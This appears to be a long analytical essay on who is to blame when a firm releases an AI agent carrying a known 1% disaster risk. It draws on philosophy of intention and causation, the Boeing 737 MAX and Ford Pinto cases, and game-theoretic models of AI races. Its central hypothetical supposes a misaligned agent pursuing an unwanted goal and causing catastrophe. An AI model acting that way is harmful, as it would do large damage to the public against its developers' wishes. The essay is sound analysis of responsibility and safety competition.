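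Most people seem to see a moral difference between means and side effects, though perhaps a modest one. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated two experiments with around 7,000 to 8,000 people each. In one, 71% accepted diverting a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, while only 17% accepted pushing a man in front of the train to save the five. But pushing someone differs from diverting a train in other ways. In the other experiment, the train was diverted in both versions, and the main difference was whether the victim's body stopped it. There, 64% accepted the death as a side effect and 53% accepted it as a means.

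### Would the plan have failed without the harm?

A fairly simple test can show whether someone intended a harm. Suppose everything else goes to plan but the harm does not occur. The person intended the harm if and only if they would then regard the plan as at least partly a failure. Pruss (2020), in *The possibility test for intentions*, describes a formal version that philosophers such as Germain Grisez often use, in which an effect is not part of the intention if the action could fully succeed without it.

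In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), Duff applies the test to a man named Barrett, who bombed a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people who lived nearby. A court convicted him of murder on the grounds that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. But he wanted a hole in the wall, and his plan would have worked just as well if everyone nearby had survived. So he did not intend the deaths, even if he was sure they would happen.

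Firm A passes this test even more clearly. If no disaster occurs, the managers get everything they hoped for. The deaths made no difference to whether Barrett succeeded, but a disaster would cost Firm A $100 billion and ruin its plan. In this respect the managers are more like a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation, except that the surgeon takes the risk for the sake of the person who bears it.

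The test's obvious weakness is that people can describe their plans very narrowly. Duff imagines someone who cuts off a person's head to try out a new guillotine and insists that the death was only a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have no agreed solution. Duff suggests treating two effects as one if the first cannot occur without the second, but is uncertain about this. In Firm A's case, a disaster is clearly a separate effect from the release, since 99 releases out of 100 would not lead to one. But releasing this agent always exposes the world to a 1% risk of disaster, so the managers cannot claim to have chosen the release but not the risk.

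Even so, the managers did not strictly intend the risk, because they would have been delighted to learn that it was zero. Duff distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. Someone who knows that walking across a snowy lawn will leave footprints, and walks across it anyway, intends to cross the lawn but not to mark the snow. But if there was a good reason to leave the snow untouched, the walker marks it intentionally and has to answer for it.

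By the same reasoning, Firm A's managers intended to release the agent despite the risk. Duff writes that doing something one realises could cause harm is "to create the risk of that harm intentionally", but that the harm itself is not intended. So the managers created the risk intentionally and were reckless about the disaster.

Lawyers sometimes define "intention" more broadly. Jeremy Bentham called the expected side effects of an action "obliquely" intentional, and English law still has a version of this idea. Ashton (2021), the source of a slide on culpability in Krueger's post, quotes the direction that judges give to juries in murder cases. Jurors may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this, a standard that a 1% risk falls far short of.

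### Would they have gone ahead if they had been sure?

The failure test separates people who want a harm from everyone else, but it groups Firm A with people who know their actions will do terrible damage and don't care. To tell these apart, we can ask whether the decision-makers would have gone ahead if they had been certain that the harm would follow. Duff asks this about Barrett, and suggests that someone who would have stopped was not wholeheartedly willing to kill.

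| Case | Would the plan fail without the harm? | Would they go ahead if certain of the harm? | Attitude to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm releases an agent to wreck a rival's network | Yes | Yes | Wanted it |
| Grace's businessman Bob, who expects AI to take over in several hundred years | No | Yes | Accepted the harm itself |
| Firm A | No | No | Accepted only a risk of it |

Firm A would not release an agent that was certain to cause a disaster, because the firm would earn $10 billion and lose $100 billion. But this depends on how much of the damage the firm has to pay for. Suppose a disaster would cost the firm only $5 billion, while everyone else still lost $5 trillion. Managers who cared only about profit would then release the agent even if they were sure of a disaster, since the firm would come out $5 billion ahead. They still would not want the disaster, and would prefer an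 agent that harmed nobody, but they would be accepting a certain catastrophe rather than a risk of one.

A firm therefore deserves little moral credit for not wanting a disaster. In the original case, the managers may hate the idea of harming the public or only that of losing $100 billion, but they make the same decision either way. Their private messages might reveal which it was. Their willingness to impose a $50 billion expected loss on everyone else suggests that they gave little weight to the public's losses.

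An actor can also want a risk without wanting the harm. Suppose a government releases an unstable military agent because it hopes the danger will frighten a rival into negotiating. The plan would fail if the rival knew the agent was perfectly safe. The government therefore intends the risk, although it would regard an actual disaster as the worst possible result. Firm A only tolerates its risk and would pay something to remove it.

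### Knobe's chairman

All this assumes that investigators can decide what someone intended before deciding how much to blame them. A famous experiment suggests that people often decide on blame first.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story is identical except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent to that.

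Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories, the chairman has the same aim and the same foresight, and his plan doesn't depend on what happens to the environment.

Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people. In both stories, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders soldiers up it. He knows the move will put them in the line of fire in the first story and take them out of it in the second. For the first story, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while 30% said of the second that he intentionally took them out of danger. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

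These samples were small, but much larger ones have produced the same result. Klein and colleagues gave the chairman stories to 7,982 people and asked them to rate how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale. The harm averaged 5.34 and the benefit 2.17, a slightly larger effect than the original. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, found an even bigger gap in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In that sample, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the benefit intentional. Managers were nearly 5 percentage points more likely than other people to say that the chairman had done the harm intentionally.

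The effect may not be universal. In the German sample it was about 20 points weaker among first-generation immigrants. The Persian-language paper *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, from Iran, tested sixteen scenarios on 416 university students and did not find the asymmetry in any scenario. Only 26 students read each one, but a gap as large as the German one should still have been visible. The difference could come from the scenarios, the translation of "intentionally" or the culture.

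The effect has no agreed explanation. Knobe suggested that people are readier to blame someone for a bad side effect than to praise someone for a good one, and that this shapes what they call intentional. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people talk this way but doubt that it shows what they mean by "intentional". Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally can sound like an excuse, so people may avoid saying it. Others think that blame distorts people's judgement.

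Duff's account makes the answers look more reasonable. If calling a side effect intentional means the person must answer for it, then people should judge harms and benefits differently, because a harm is a reason against acting and a benefit is not. Duff gave a similar example thirteen years before the experiment. An employer who opens a factory in a poor area only because labour is cheap does not intentionally help the unemployed, even if the employer knows they will benefit. On this view, the people in the park were saying that the chairman was responsible for the harm, not that he was trying to cause it.

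It is risky to apply the percentages directly to Firm A. The chairman knows the harm will happen and is indifferent to it, whereas Firm A's managers think a disaster unlikely and would hate it, so people might well be less inclined to call that disaster intentional. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust a jury, a journalist or a commission of inquiry that says a developer "intended" a catastrophe, because they may be reporting how angry they are. It is safer to ask whether the developer's plan needed the harm before discussing blame. Business plans and internal messages can help to answer that.

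### What exactly did nobody want?

People can prefer a gamble without wanting every outcome it could lead to. Firm A's managers preferred a 1% risk of disaster to giving up the revenue, although disaster was the result they wanted least. Similarly, people who drive to work prefer a small chance of a fatal crash to staying at home, without wanting to crash.

This removes some of the difficulty Christiano saw in the phrase "what H wants". A company can want its agent to behave well and still choose to release one that might not. Accepting that risk does not mean the company wants the agent's goal, so the agent is still misaligned. Its misalignment does not change the fact that the managers chose to release it. Krueger is right that they knew about the danger, and Byrnes is right that they did not want the result.

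Whether "nobody wanted it" is true therefore depends on what "it" refers to. At Firm A, nobody wanted the disaster or the agent's goal. The managers didn't want the risk only in the weak sense that they would have preferred the same revenue without it. They very much wanted the release. The argument for putting alignment first starts from what almost nobody wants, which refers only to the disaster.

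## Separating the technical defect from the decision to release

Firm A's managers wanted to release the agent but did not want the disaster, and the agent did the damage. One newspaper could truthfully report that a misaligned agent caused the disaster, and another that reckless managers did, because the two reports would describe different parts of the same chain of events.

### The but-for test

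Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this but-for test by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American law on crimes and civil wrongs. To apply it to Firm A, assume the unlucky case, in which releasing the faulty agent leads to disaster.

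| | Managers release the agent | Managers keep it in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the unwanted goal | Disaster | No disaster |
| Agent does not have it | No disaster | No disaster |

Firm A could have prevented the disaster either by fixing the agent or by keeping it in the laboratory, so the disaster depended on both the defect and the release.

This is the usual result, but there are exceptions. The release fails the test if the agent could have done the same damage while the firm's own staff were using it, or if a rival would have released an equally dangerous agent the next day. The defect fails the test if some customer would have used a perfectly obedient agent to cause the same disaster on purpose.

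The causal judgment also depends on which aspect of an event one imagines removing. In an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry (2005), the legal scholar Tony Honoré points out that courts look for a link between particular aspects of events. A motorist's speed may have caused a collision, but the fact that the car was a Mercedes did not. Suppose Firm A's managers also skipped a security review to save time, and the review could never have revealed the unwanted goal. Then the release caused the disaster, but skipping the review did not. Investigators who find a shortcut must still show that the harm depended on it.

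### Why "the" cause has no purely causal answer

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest so wet that it will burn only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. He gives each event the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and sets the fire equal to the smaller of the two values. Firm A's disaster has the same form:

Disaster = min(Defect, Release)

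Swapping "Defect" and "Release" leaves the equation unchanged, so any reason for calling one the cause and the other a background condition must come from outside the equation.

Some philosophers think there is no good reason to single out one condition as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote John Stuart Mill's view that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call only one of them the cause. David Lewis called the usual way of choosing one "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss its principles.

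But people who choose different causes may be answering different questions, in which case their dispute is largely a misunderstanding. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses a famine in India that follows a drought. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in a wetter one, while the government's failure to store food explains why it struck India and not a country with reserves. Similarly, an engineer may ask why this agent did damage when last year's did not, and the answer is the defect. A regulator may ask why Firm A's agent did damage when another firm's equally faulty agent did none, and the answer is that only Firm A released its agent.

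### Later acts that break the chain

Lawyers have to decide who is responsible for the harm. In the best-known account of how they do this, *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges rely on the same common-sense principles as everyone else. The main ones, as Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, are that people treat abnormal conditions and free, deliberate human acts as causes. For example, an ordinary person blames a house fire on a short circuit or a dropped cigarette, not on the oxygen in the air.

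A later act can also break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. Suppose A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are about to die out, B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré, who give this example, say that B caused the forest fire and A did not.

Firm A's managers resemble B in that they acted later, releasing a faulty agent that the engineers had built. But B wanted the fire to spread, while the managers were only reckless about a disaster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law requires a later actor who breaks the causal chain to be a responsible agent, to act free of coercion and of any motive that the earlier party supplied, and to be highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm. Negligence is not enough, but recklessness sometimes is, so Firm A's release is a borderline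 case.

The answer matters most when different parties are responsible for the defect and the release. If Firm A had bought the agent from a supplier who warned it of the 1% risk, the supplier might argue that Firm A's decision broke the chain of causation. A firm that both builds and releases an agent can't make that argument, although its engineers might.

Firm A would have a poor argument if it claimed that the agent, by acting last, broke the causal chain. One reason is that modern law, as Honoré notes, holds only people and bodies such as companies and states responsible. Also, in Hart and Honoré's treatment, a hurricane that unexpectedly spreads a small fire can break the chain back to whoever lit it, but not if that person had read a reliable forecast of the hurricane. The testers' estimate of a 1% chance gave Firm A's managers a much weaker warning than such a forecast, but it makes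 the agent's behaviour hard to call unforeseeable.

Lipton thinks this account lets too many people off. Suppose someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy tricks a visitor into stepping in. Hart and Honoré say that the boy's act breaks the causal chain, but Lipton would still call the carelessness a cause if it made the injury significantly more likely. The account also leaves unclear what counts as a free act. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, argues that this takes a value judgement, because we have to decide whether a threat was serious enough to justify giving in to it. A manager who pleads that the rival left no choice is therefore making a claim about causation as well as blame, because the less free the release was, the less able it is to break the causal chain back to the defect.

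### Causes that violate a norm

Hitchcock and Knobe have a different explanation of how people choose which factor to call the cause. In one of the experiments they discuss, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The problem would not have happened if either of them had left a pen, but participants on average agreed that Professor Smith had caused it (5.2 out of 7) and tended to disagree that the assistant had.

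Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to things worth changing. A student who fails an exam could truthfully say she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more helpful for her to think about how much she drank the night before. Likewise, it makes more sense to stop the professor from breaking the rule than to stop the assistant from following it.

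At Firm A, the managers broke a fairly basic moral rule against gambling with other people's lives for money, so this account seems to favour the release as the cause. But norms can also concern how often something happens or what the law requires. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. People may call the belt a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but they will blame the force of the crash if the belt met the standard. If a law required every agent to have less than a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, Firm A's agent would be like the weak seat belt, and its defect would stand out much more as a cause.

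People can also disagree about which norm to use. Dray describes how two historians disagreed about the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler's aggressive policies were normal for a great power and attributed the war to other countries' failure to contain or accommodate Germany. Hugh Trevor-Roper judged Hitler by a higher standard and blamed him. If rushed releases are common among AI developers, someone with Taylor's outlook might consider Firm A's normal and look for the cause in the defect or in weak regulation. I think this is a reason not to rely on how common a practice is, since a reckless practice can still cause harm when everyone adopts it.

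Identifying causes by looking for broken norms can also mislead. Some experiments suggest that people name a rule-breaker as the cause even when the rule had nothing to do with the outcome. People could easily make this mistake about Firm A's skipped security review.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid choosing a single cause by giving each one a score:

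Degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor being scored. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

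When Firm A is the only developer involved, the disaster already depends on both the defect and the release, so each has an N of 0 and a score of 1.

Suppose that three firms have built agents with the same faulty training method, and that any one of the agents would be enough to cause the disaster. If all three release at once, Firm A cannot prevent the disaster by holding back. Both rivals would also have to hold back before Firm A's decision mattered, so N is 2 and each release scores 1/3. The faulty method still scores 1, because correcting it would have made all three agents safe.

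In a race, it may be more likely that Firm A releases first and the other two would have released if it hadn't. By the plain but-for test, Firm A's release made no difference, even though it was the only firm that released anything. The rivals score 0 because their agents never left the laboratory. Firm A's score depends on which alternatives we allow. If we may hold the rivals to what they actually did, which was nothing, Firm A's decision was critical and scores 1. But that means imagining that two firms that were ready to release would not have done so. If we rule this out as unrealistic, we have to change both rivals' plans before Firm A's decision becomes critical, and Firm A scores 1/3. Chockler and Halpern get two answers in the same way for two children who throw stones at a bottle, where the first stone to arrive breaks it.

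| Case | Firm A's release | Each rival's decision | The shared defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A alone | 1 | – | 1 |
| All three release at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Firm A releases, and the others would have | 1 or 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

A lower score is a weak defence in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, the law holds each wrongdoer liable. When one act forestalls another, the law holds liable the person who acted, not the one who was waiting.

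The scores in a row can add up to more than 1 because each measures how close a factor came to being decisive, not its share of a fixed total. In the simplest case, they add up to 2. Similarly, the law can hold each joint wrongdoer fully liable for the same harm. Courts may still divide the damages between them into shares that add up to 100%, but that is a separate task from identifying causes.

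The agent's misalignment and the managers' responsibility are separate matters, and establishing one does not reduce the other. People who argue about whether a disaster was "really" misalignment or human failure often seem to assume that more of one means less of the other.

Halpern admits that the formula is crude. It counts changes regardless of how difficult they are, so persuading two rival companies to wait counts the same as changing two votes. He suggests giving some changes more weight, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

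The score also doesn't account for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern cover this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. Firm A's managers thought there was a 1% chance that their release would be fully responsible for a disaster, so their degree of blame is 0.01. This number is small even though the expected loss is still $51 billion (1% of the $5.1 trillion total loss), because the definition leaves out the size of the harm. It also leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so it can't replace a judgement about recklessness.

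### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a useful real case because several official bodies investigated the same two crashes and divided the causes differently. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The competition came from Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, its existing A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought its jets from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 from Airbus. The next month, Boeing announced the 737 MAX, also an old design with new engines. Boeing wanted regulators to treat it as another version of the 737 so that pilots would need little extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required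 simulator training.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To offset this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and do it again after the pilots corrected it. The Lion Air crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control.

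MCAS was too simple to have aims of its own, so it was not misaligned in the way Firm A's agent is. But it did something Boeing did not want, and it could hurt people only because Boeing put it into service.

Boeing had some warning about MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. This evidence is far from enough to show that Boeing's leaders expected a crash when they launched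 the aircraft.

The months between the crashes look more like Firm A's case. By then Boeing and the FAA knew what MCAS could do. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened three months later.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the reliance on one sensor, gaps in the manual, a repair shop's poor calibration of the sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. They put the factors in chronological order and said the order did not show how much each had contributed. This is consistent with Mill's view that the cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that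 produced it.

The US House of Representatives' transport committee was more selective. In 2020 it blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. It also described how competition with the A320neo had pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The committee's job was to find out how a company and its regulator had failed in their duties, so it naturally concentrated on broken norms.

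Investigators disagreed about the pilots' role in the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but wanted to add the crew's performance, because it thought they could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if the board was right, the pilots' mistakes probably would not break the causal chain back to Boeing under Hart and Honoré's account. Unlike someone who pours petrol on a fire, the pilots were struggling with an emergency that the defect had created.

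In 2022, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the people who died in the two crashes were legally victims of Boeing's conspiracy to deceive the FAA. He applied the but-for test, reasoning that without the deception the FAA would have required more training, and that properly trained pilots would have prevented both crashes.

All these findings are compatible, except on whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered. Before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing still had to fix the aircraft itself by changing MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly.

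### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto is an even more famous case of a company supposedly releasing a dangerous product to keep up with its competitors. Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics site at the University of Texas, tells the familiar story that Ford was racing to match Japanese imports and beat General Motors and Chrysler, and sold the Pinto even though it routinely failed rear-end collision tests. In many versions, Ford also calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 per car on a safer fuel system.

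The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged much of this story in 1991. He pointed out that Ford had prepared the notorious calculation for the federal safety regulator, and that it was about fuel leaks in rollovers and covered vehicles across the whole industry. He also cited an official count of 27 deaths in rear-end fires, far below the 500 or more that a well-known magazine article had claimed. There is little doubt that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable from behind, but it is less clear how coldly Ford made the decision. The Pinto is therefore a weaker precedent for a knowing release than its reputation suggests, and the 737 MAX is a better one.

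### Tracing a failure back to people

People design every machine and decide to use it, so every engineering failure might seem to be a human failure if we trace it back far enough. That would make the label "human failure" useless.

This would be right if every human decision that passes the but-for test counted as a human failure. But that definition is too broad, as an example from Honoré shows. A doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible for it.

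A human failure requires more than a but-for cause. Somebody must have fallen short of what they should have done with the information they had or should have had, and the harm must have depended on that shortfall. Firm A's managers meet both conditions because they should have waited, and waiting would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. If a developer tested competently and found nothing, its decision to release is also a but-for cause but not a human failure.

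People sometimes judge that an AI failure is nobody's fault. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) label each failure separately for how far people intended or should have foreseen it, how preventable it was, and when in the product's life the problem arose. They classify the fatal Uber crash as negligent and place the problem in testing. But they classify a crash in which a Tesla had prompted its driver to take over as accidental, meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and as very difficult to prevent. They admit that some of these judgements are subjective. Still, they would not have needed the accidental category if every failure could be traced back to a human failure.

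It would be just as unhelpful to reverse the argument and call every reckless release an engineering failure, on the grounds that a sufficiently well-engineered agent would be safe even in the hands of reckless managers.

There is still no neutral rule for how far back to trace a harm. Dray explains that people usually trace it to a voluntary act or an abnormal condition and are reluctant to go further. But what counts as normal depends on what we expect of people. In the famine example, a peasant who expects little from the government blames the drought, while an international food agency blames the government. Similarly, we will tend to stop at the defect if we expect little of AI developers, but go back to the release if we expect them to wait when their own testers report a 1% chance of catastrophe. We might go back further still, to the rival that was two months behind, if we think it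 left the managers no real choice.

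## Judging how far competition forced the decision

Managers who release an unsafe system during a race often say that their rival left them no choice. They may mean only that waiting would have been expensive, which excuses very little because most safety measures are expensive. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, helps to work out when the claim means something stronger.

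### Two kinds of race

Suppose Firm A and its rival each have an unsafe agent, and each must either release it now or wait until it is safe. In the tables below, each cell gives Firm A's payoff and then the rival's, and higher numbers are better. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

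Firm A does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. The rival is in the same position, so both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

The race could also be a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a hare alone:

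| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Firm A releases | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now Firm A does best by matching its rival. If the rival waits, Firm A gets 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing. If the rival releases, Firm A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. With these numbers, Firm A should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to wait.

Managers can blame the rival in either game, but they have a better excuse in a stag hunt, because they would have waited if they had trusted the rival to wait too. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have released the agent even with that trust.

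Which game a real race resembles depends on whether a firm would gain by being the only one to release. By releasing now, Firm A takes on an expected loss of about $1 billion that it could avoid by waiting. If its rival waits, releasing now also gives Firm A a six-month head start. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that head start would earn Firm A more than $1 billion in extra business. If it would earn less, the race is a stag hunt, assuming that Firm A would lose more than $1 billion by waiting while its rival released.

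*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. Someone who builds it alone gains W if the system is aligned and loses D if it causes a disaster, which happens with probability q. Building alone is better than nobody building only if

(1 − q) × W > q × D, or q < W / (W + D)

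A 10% risk of disaster is enough to make the race a stag hunt if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement not to build should be feasible. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by breaking such an agreement, and the hard part is verifying that the others are keeping it.

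W and D are the gains and losses of whoever decides, not of the world. One reader replied that for an individual leader, superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make W enormous. The decision-maker may also escape most of the world's loss, which would make D small. Firm A would gain $10 billion or lose $100 billion, so its threshold is about 9%, and at a 1% risk it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it had to pay for the whole $5.1 trillion loss, the threshold would drop to about 0.2%, and the same 1% risk would put it in a stag hunt.

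Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the competition among leading AI developers and countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else, and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even if it risks human extinction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that people who favour racing assume a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that they overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. How far competition forced a decision therefore depends on what the particular competitors stood to gain and lose, and an investigator can't settle a case just by showing that there was a race.

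### How much safety would a rational team give up?

Real developers have more choices than releasing or waiting. They can skip some of their tests and keep the rest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this decision:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
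- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and builds the AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. It is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If µ is high, the most capable team will probably win even if it is careful, but if µ is low, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by cutting corners.

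Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They find that each team chooses

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

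The teams stop there because a further cut in safety would gain them no more than they lose. If one team cuts its safety to 0.74, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. A win is worth about 0.75 on average, so the team gains about 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. If both teams had started at complete safety, a team making the same cut would gain 0.0067 and lose 0.005, so each would have been tempted.

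Neither team gets anything for the 25% risk. Each still wins half the time, just as it would if both had been completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. With µ still at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
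| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, because losing to a rival matters less.

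More surprisingly, information can reduce safety, because teams that know they are weak cut corners to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader acts safely only if it is well ahead. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of just 0.2.

This last result depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. They find that publishing every state's capabilities is then safer than letting each state know only its own, unless small leads are nearly decisive. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger when they discover they are close.

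*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a state that has fallen behind. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state won't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. A leader facing such a rival would have a poor excuse for rushing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though they can expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. So managers could sincerely want the race to stop and still take part in it.

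Competition need not force a developer to abandon safety altogether. In the original model, teams take no precautions only if capability has almost no effect on who wins. A developer that skipped nearly all its tests can't blame the race without explaining why greater capability would have done so little to help it win.

### What people do in race games

Real people may not follow these equilibria. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online. Each player ran a company and competed against one other player. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

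The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 for a tie. But a player who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who always chose Unsafe, depending on the version of the game, and proportionally lower for players who chose it less often.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who would choose Unsafe either.

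Many people chose Unsafe even at 90% risk, although Safe would have earned more on average against a careful rival. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would win about 122 points but keep them only a tenth of the time, for an average of 12. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, doing the same would earn about 7 points on average, and always choosing Safe about 5. Players who never switched would therefore do best by matching their rival's choice, as in a stag hunt.

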